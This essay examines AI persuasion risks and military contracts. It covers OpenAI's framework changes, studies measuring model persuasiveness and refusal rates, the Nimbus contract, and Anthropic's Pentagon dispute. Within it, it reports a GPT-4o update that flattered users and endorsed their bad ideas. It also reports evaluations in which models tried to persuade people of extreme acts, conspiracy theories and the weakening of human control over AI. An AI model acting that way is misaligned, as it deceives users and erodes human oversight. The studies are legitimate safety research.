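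Ten days after OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, a fault in ChatGPT tested the checks outside the framework. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The Model Spec already said that OpenAI's models shouldn't flatter people. According to the company's account of 2 May, its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users complained within days, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The old category might not have caught the fault either, because it concerned changing people's minds, and the new GPT-4o mostly agreed with them. But the episode counts against relying on a written rule and monitoring alone.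 OpenAI seems to agree, since it promised to add tests for flattery and to treat it as a reason to block a release.

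## Experiments on persuasion: is the risk measurable, and do models refuse?

Experiments can check two parts of OpenAI's claim. The company said that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for a tracked risk. Whether that is true depends partly on whether persuasion can be measured and how much damage it could do. OpenAI also said that rules for its models and users deal with the risk, which is reassuring only if the models follow those rules. Since 2025, researchers have learned a great deal about how persuasive models are, but less about how reliably they refuse.

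### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and several universities. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In each conversation, the researchers told the model to persuade the participant to take a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the text conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

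The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. GPT-4.5, the last model OpenAI rated for persuasion, moved it by 10.5 points. It was also 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

The size of the model mattered less than many people feared. The researchers estimated that training with ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with a modest budget could probably do the same, and OpenAI's rules would not apply.

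Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is awkward for the Model Spec's rule on political manipulation, which applies only to targeted messages. The method that worked best in these experiments, packing a conversation with claims, is mostly allowed. (A real campaign would also use personal data to choose whom to contact, which the study didn't test.)

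Persuasiveness can also jump without much warning. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions differed only in the training OpenAI did after the main training run. The newer version's claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. OpenAI might have missed the jump in persuasiveness even under version 1 of its Preparedness Framework, which tied repeat tests mainly to growth in computing power.

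### Against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using models that included ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

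The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policy positions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

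| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

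The models seemed to rely on broad knowledge and quick replies rather than an irresistible psychological trick. The ban on copying and pasting may have slowed the human persuaders, and a friend or a doctor might do better than these strangers did.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. Donating is a real action, but it cost participants at most £1. A separate benchmark, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that leading models also outperformed campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

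These results would have been hard to place on OpenAI's old scale. Models that beat champion debaters have passed the Medium level. A debater who talks to one stranger at a time falls short of the High level's "country-wide change agent", but a model that can hold a million such conversations at once is arguably closer. Under version 1, OpenAI would have had to decide which level fitted before releasing the model.

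### What was left months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated their opinions a second time, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

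In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together, the two follow-ups suggest that a single conversation shifts opinion substantially for weeks and slightly for months. Neither study tested what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive model every day, though many people use chatbots daily.

### Which of OpenAI's criteria the results meet

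The experiments bear on three of the five criteria: whether persuasion is measurable, severe, and instantaneous or irremediable.

Persuasion is measurable in the ordinary sense. The researchers chose their main analyses in advance and got similar results in separate experiments. OpenAI's criterion is stricter, and a shift in opinion on British policy doesn't track the potential for mass harm very closely. Researchers also can't ethically try to persuade real people to join a terrorist group, so the worst cases will remain untested. But OpenAI accepts indirect tests for other risks. For example, it judges biological risk partly by how well a model provides information useful for making a weapon. By that standard, persuasion looks measurable enough.

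The results fall far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Large average effects in an experiment are not mass harm, mainly because the experiment supplies the audience's attention, which a propagandist has to win. Holding the study's typical 14-minute conversation with a million voters would take more than 230,000 hours of their time. At the roughly £12 an hour that the researchers paid participants, this would cost £2.8 million, and a campaign that paid voters to listen would almost certainly be noticed. Without payment, most people would leave the conversation early. The campaign's opponents could also use the same models. Ten months later, the average voter would have moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

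A more worrying case is someone using a model to talk people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. The change in opinion would have to last only a few weeks to do damage, and the 2025 follow-up suggests that much of it would. With enough listeners, thousands of people could die. This is at least a causal path of the kind OpenAI's criteria require, though nobody has shown that it is likely. The main limit is again the number of people who would listen. OpenAI could learn more about that number from its own usage records than from any experiment.

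The same case shows why the fading of opinions only partly settles whether the harm is irremediable. People's views drifted back without correction, which counts against Mowshowitz's fear that a persuaded public could never recover. But a vote or a refused vaccine isn't undone when the opinion behind it fades. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, so they would have had little reason to look for a correction.

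OpenAI therefore has a good argument that persuasion fails its severe-harm criterion, and a weaker argument that it fails the other two. None of this evidence had been published when OpenAI dropped the category, and much of it would have suited a Research Category.

### Persuasion tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI did have its own tests, which it reported in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes three. In ChangeMyView, people judged how persuasive a model's arguments were, but the arguments replied to other people's posts, not the judges' own. In MakeMePay, the model tried to get another model to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, to say a particular word.

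These tests were cheap and repeatable, but Kowal and colleagues point out that a simulated victim may not respond as a person would, and that the scenarios are narrow. A high score on MakeMeSay is weak evidence of how a model would affect an election. If OpenAI doubted that persuasion was measurable, the limits of its own tests gave it some reason for doubt. The Hackenburg experiments are much better evidence, but they need thousands of paid participants, and OpenAI would have had trouble repeating them for every release.

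In the GPT-4.5 card of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) rated the model Medium for persuasion after safeguards. The safeguards it listed were training on political persuasion tasks, dedicated monitoring, and investigations of influence operations and improper political activity. Seven weeks later, in April, OpenAI gave much the same investigations as a reason for handling persuasion outside the framework, with the investigations now replacing a persuasion rating rather than accompanying one.

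The card also includes a set of hostile prompts designed to trick models into giving illicit advice or help with extremism, political persuasion and self-harm. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of them, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI made the set difficult on purpose and didn't publish a separate figure for political persuasion, so these results don't show how well the models followed the rule on political manipulation.

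OpenAI reported in the card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under version 2 of the framework, that neither model reached High in any of the three remaining Tracked Categories. The card's main refusal tests covered harassment, hate, extremist propaganda, illicit advice and self-harm, among other subjects, but had no category for political persuasion. OpenAI may still run persuasion tests and could add them to any later card, but version 2 doesn't require it to. Outside researchers can do some of this testing, as they did when they included GPT-5.4 in the 2026 experiments, but they usually get access to a model only after its release.

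### Whether models refuse to persuade

Even a very persuasive model might do little harm if it reliably refused to persuade people of harmful things. Kowal and colleagues, most of them at universities or the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure whether models try to persuade or refuse. They told a model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, of a statement the user initially disbelieved. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the reply was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identified refusals. The test used 100 statements in each of six categories, including harmless opinions, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and extreme subjects such as torture and mass murder.

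GPT-4o attempted to persuade the user in 59 of the 100 extreme cases, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts. This is probably because OpenAI had trained the model to recognise requests for help with a crime, and the training didn't carry over to requests to talk someone else into one. That is an important weakness in a replacement that depends on refusals, since a list of forbidden acts doesn't automatically cover persuading people to commit them.

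OpenAI's later models did better. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.1.

| OpenAI model | Extreme subjects | Conspiracy theories and undermining human control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Attempted persuasion in 59 of 100 cases | Attempted almost always |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on some subjects, attempted in more than 15% of cases on others | Did not refuse |
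| o3 and o4-mini | Refused almost always | Refused some requests |
| GPT-5.1 | Attempted almost never | Refused 15% to 20% of requests |

FAR.AI had sent its results to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer models, including GPT-5, then made far fewer attempts. The disclosure may have helped, although o3 and o4-mini were already refusing before the results came out. OpenAI has shown that refusals can work on the most extreme subjects, but GPT-5.1 still complied with at least four in five requests on conspiracy theories.

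Google's results are mixed evidence for tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind's safety framework has a harmful manipulation category, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the 2026 test, including on the extreme subjects. Its compliance rate dropped from about 90% to 25% when the researchers had it reason for longer. OpenAI has no such category, yet its model was safer in the test. Google's category did lead to a public finding, however. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to manipulate than its predecessors. Google found no evidence that the model was also better at manipulation, though the test was too small to be sure.

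The Attempt to Persuade Eval has obvious limits. It used a simulated user instead of real people, and its prompts told the model openly what to do, which a careful manipulator would avoid. The automatic judge agreed with human judges 84% of the time. When the researchers tried five judges on GPT-4o's replies to the extreme prompts, with the same simulated user, the share counted as persuasion attempts ranged from 56% to 65%. That range is narrow enough to show a serious problem but too wide to rank two similar models.

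Refusals are harder to test on politics than on torture, because people disagree about which political requests a model should refuse. Most models in the 2025 test argued for nearly every controversial statement, but a model that argues one side of a political question isn't necessarily breaking OpenAI's rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines test prompts apparently based on OpenAI's old ban on campaign material for specific demographic groups. One prompt asked for campaign materials suited to various groups but left out the word "political", and Meta's Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. A researcher who counted that answer as a violation would be measuring the vagueness of the prompt. Another prompt asked for policy proposals for a candidate, which was clearly allowed.

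*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes an attempt to train small models to refuse political persuasion, and calls the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". Setting that boundary means weighing the risk of helping manipulators against the risk of withholding political information people have a right to. OpenAI has put its choice in writing, so researchers can at least test its models against it, as *SpecEval* did for GPT-4.1. The Washington Post's tests of ChatGPT were spot checks and can't give a reliable refusal rate.

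A better test would send ChatGPT the same political request hundreds of times, half asking for a message to a general audience and half for a message to a particular voter whose worries the request describes. Under the Model Spec, the model should write most of the general messages and refuse to write the manipulative targeted ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test for OpenAI's current models, though it would cost far less than the Hackenburg experiments and OpenAI could run it before every release.

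## Contracts for military use: what was agreed after the restrictions went

The Intercept reported that until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned any activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then replaced the list with a rule against using its service to harm yourself or others. The new rule still gave weapons as an example but no longer mentioned the military.

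OpenAI presented the change mostly as editing. According to The Decoder, its spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and apply. He stressed that the remaining rules also applied to the military, but wouldn't say whether the rule against harm excluded all military use. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI also said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old ban might have covered this work. That is a fair objection to the old wording, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have fixed it.

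Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, told The Intercept that the remaining language was vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. The new rule is easy to apply to a soldier who asks for help building a bomb. The old ban also covered an army that uses ChatGPT to translate intercepted messages, schedule ammunition deliveries or rank buildings by military importance. It is much less clear whether the new rule does, because none of these uses is obviously developing or using a weapon.

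Arguments about how far a general rule reaches tend to go nowhere, because the company interprets its own rule. A contract is better evidence, since it determines which uses a supplier can refuse when a customer wants something that the old ban would have stopped. Contracts also cover places that experiments can't reach. Researchers can send ChatGPT a political request and see whether it refuses, but they can't do that with a model on a classified network. (A right to refuse doesn't prove that a company would use it, of course.)

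### Google's contract with Israel

Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government for at least seven years. Responding to critics of the deal, Google spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk said that the Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, gave the same assurance about everything on its public cloud, in remarks quoted by No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against the contract.

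The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that contract documents and an internal Google email showed Nimbus ran under an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government had drafted together, not under Google's general terms.

The Intercept (2025) later reported on Google's ability to enforce any contract terms, drawing on an internal document it had obtained in which Google assessed the risk that Israel would use its products to violate human rights. Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and it was "not permitted to restrict" the types of services and information the government chose. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who read parts of the document, concluded that Google knew of the risk and would have little ability to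 identify or reduce it. Google declined to answer detailed questions and repeated a statement from the previous year that it had been clear about the contract and its terms.

The strongest evidence comes from Israeli finance ministry documents obtained by The Guardian, including a finalised version of the contract. *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*, an article on the leak republished by Pearls and Irritations, reports that the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. They also can't suspend Israel's access. Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees or shareholders might pressure the companies to withdraw, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The contract also requires the companies to notify Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand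 over its data. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation, but their denial addresses the secret notice and not the ban on suspension.

Google's statement that the ministry "agreed to comply" and the leaked terms can both be accurate. Suppose an Israeli military unit uses Google's image analysis to choose people for air strikes. Under its standard cloud contract, Google could suspend the customer. Under Nimbus, Google would probably never learn what the unit was doing. If it found out from a newspaper, it could complain to the ministry but couldn't switch the service off.

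Google also says it didn't design the contract for sensitive military work, but the Israeli government requires the country's leading arms manufacturers to use Nimbus, which makes that assurance harder to accept. The documents show that Google gave up the power to stop sensitive military uses, but not that any took place, because a list of customers doesn't show what they run on Google's servers.

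Google signed the contract while its old AI Principles were in force, and those principles gave the company no more control over this customer than the 2025 principles would have.

### What the Pentagon asked for and why Anthropic refused

The 2026 dispute has a much better public record than Nimbus because it went to court. Most of the facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic.

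Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy was looser for military customers than for other customers, permitting foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

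In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with a "lawful purposes" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two bans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for each ban. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) This ban therefore rested on a judgement about current technology, and Anthropic could lift it later.

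Amodei justified refusing mass surveillance by arguing that, if it was legal, this was only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was the government's purchase of Americans' personal data without a warrant. Anthropic kept a restriction where it thought the law left a gap, which is the opposite of dropping one on the grounds that the law already covers it. Anthropic may be wrong about how a court would treat purchased data, which is disputed, but a supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" has to accept the government's reading of the law until a court rejects it.

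Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new framework, which omitted the pause pledge, took effect. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", excluding it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential.

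### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic didn't give way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The evidence included an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days after the memo's date, Michael wrote that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin also found that the Pentagon hadn't treated the two bans as a security risk before the dispute. It had given Anthropic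 a top secret clearance while they were in force.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

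The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems the more natural one for a law about compromised suppliers, since a saboteur wouldn't usually negotiate openly beforehand, but she was outvoted. Law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

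The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

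Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Other suppliers can still refuse a lawful military use, but for now they risk being excluded from all Pentagon business, not only the contract in question.

### The clauses that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, allowing its models to be used on classified systems. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Unlike Google or the Pentagon, OpenAI published the main clauses, so readers can compare them with the red lines.

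| Clause | What sets the limit | A situation in which it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | Applicable law, operational requirements and safety protocols | Planning a lawful bombing campaign |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The law and the Pentagon's own policy | A weapon for which no rule requires human control |
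| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | The Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives | Monitoring under some constraint, however loose |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | The statute that limits the military's role in policing | Any help to the police that the law permits |
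| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added 2 March) | Partly the law, partly the clause itself | Surveillance aimed at foreigners that also picks up Americans |

The weapons clause is weaker than the red line it is meant to protect. OpenAI's red line has no conditions, but the clause applies only where some rule already requires human control. Suppose the Pentagon approves drones that spend two hours searching a valley for enemy radar stations and attack any they find. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander's choice of the valley and the two hours might count as enough human judgment. If so, no policy requires a person to control each attack, and the clause wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model to direct the drones. The Pentagon would have to test the system thoroughly first, but the directive already requires that.

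OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon couldn't do more under it if the government later loosened its rules. Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld, the co-founders of Virgil Law, examined this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. The sentence about testing gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", which a Pentagon lawyer could read as whatever policy is in force at the time. The difference could soon matter, because the Pentagon is due to update the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would hold the Pentagon to a directive that allows autonomous weapons.

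OpenAI did much better on surveillance at its second attempt. Suppose an agency bought a year of location records for a whole city and had a model profile the residents. Under the February wording, it could have argued that it was complying with every law on the list. The March addition rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. That plainly covers this example, however the courts eventually rule on buying data.

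Some gaps remain. The addition opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon might read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose data turns up in a search for someone else. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can't use its services without a new agreement. This restricts them for now, but they are the agencies most likely to want surveillance tools, and the terms of any new agreement are unknown.

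The addition also weakens the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. The Pentagon probably accepted the February clauses because they mostly repeat existing law and policy. That explains the March clause less well, because the clause explicitly prohibits a practice that is probably lawful. OpenAI argues that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the clause only made this explicit. If that were all, the Pentagon could have given Anthropic the same wording without giving anything up.

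Users' reactions may have helped bring about the new clause. Built In reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300% in the days after the announcement, and that Claude was the most downloaded app in the US for a while. OpenAI doesn't credit the pressure for the clause, and the timing doesn't prove a connection. But critics could object to the February wording only because OpenAI had published it.

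### OpenAI's technical safeguards

The best part of OpenAI's reply to critics is that it has safeguards beyond the contract's clauses. It runs the models on its own cloud systems, not on military devices. It keeps full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check how people use the models, and it has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working on the project. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

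The California court found that Anthropic's military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and couldn't read the risk scores that the military version of Claude recorded. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance in 2025, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from somebody else. Its contract was stricter on paper than OpenAI's, but OpenAI is probably better placed to notice a breach.

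But a safeguard can only enforce limits that are in the contract. If OpenAI's staff see a model directing drones in a way that no law or policy forbids, the Pentagon can say that the contract allows it. OpenAI argues that its cloud arrangement makes this impossible, because a fully autonomous weapon has to carry its model on board. That is a good point about a drone that must fly without a radio link, but it doesn't cover a system in which a model in the cloud chooses targets and sends them to weapons over a network.

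The Washington ruling creates a further difficulty for OpenAI's safety stack. The judges held it against Anthropic that its restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users wanted, and they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. OpenAI's stack also blocks uses, but OpenAI is in a safer position because the Pentagon agreed to it. That holds only as long as both sides agree on what the contract authorises. Trump's June memorandum, which bars suppliers from disabling military AI, adds to the difficulty.

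It is also unclear whether the general rule against harm that replaced OpenAI's military ban in 2024 still applies to this customer. The rule prohibits developing or using weapons, which is hard to reconcile with permission for "all lawful purposes", since armies develop and use weapons lawfully. The clauses OpenAI has published don't include the rule, and its current usage policies let it grant exceptions to national security partners. If the rule doesn't apply, the law has replaced it for the customer the ban was mostly about.

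Much less is public about what Google agreed to, and the company doesn't seem to have published the terms. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Google's 2025 principles included no specific ban on weapons for it to defend in the negotiations, though it could still have refused particular uses.

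### Who should set the limits

The government's main reply is that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be certain what the supplier will do.

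The Pentagon's best example is a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A general would understandably not want to phone a software company during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

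Anthropic agrees with more of this than the public quarrel suggests. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it had the right to choose another supplier. Judge Lin also said it had that right. The remaining disagreement is whether a company may exclude a category of use in advance and keep the contract. Thayer's argument is strong against a veto during an operation but weaker against a ban agreed before the work starts, because commanders then know what the tool is for, as they do with any equipment that has a stated limit.

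Anthropic was a willing military supplier despite its two bans. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index criticised its military work. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, and says the company has never objected to a particular military operation. Under Anthropic's terms, officers could use Claude to plan air strikes if people chose the targets and approved the attacks. The bans excluded a small part of what a model can do in a war, as Anthropic stressed.

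### What stays secret

OpenAI has published only selected clauses of its contract, so outsiders can't check whether other terms weaken or strengthen them. Outsiders also don't know how the contract settles disputes over what counts as lawful, or whether OpenAI must keep supplying the models during one. The Nimbus contract is public only because someone leaked it.

Even less is known about actual use. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, but no outsider can verify this. OpenAI's cleared staff may see more, though they presumably can't talk about it. OpenAI hasn't said whether its classifiers have ever stopped a military request, or how it would tell the public if the Pentagon crossed a red line. Anthropic's case became public because the company refused and then sued. A supplier that accepts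 a use it once banned has no reason to sue, so the public may never learn of it.
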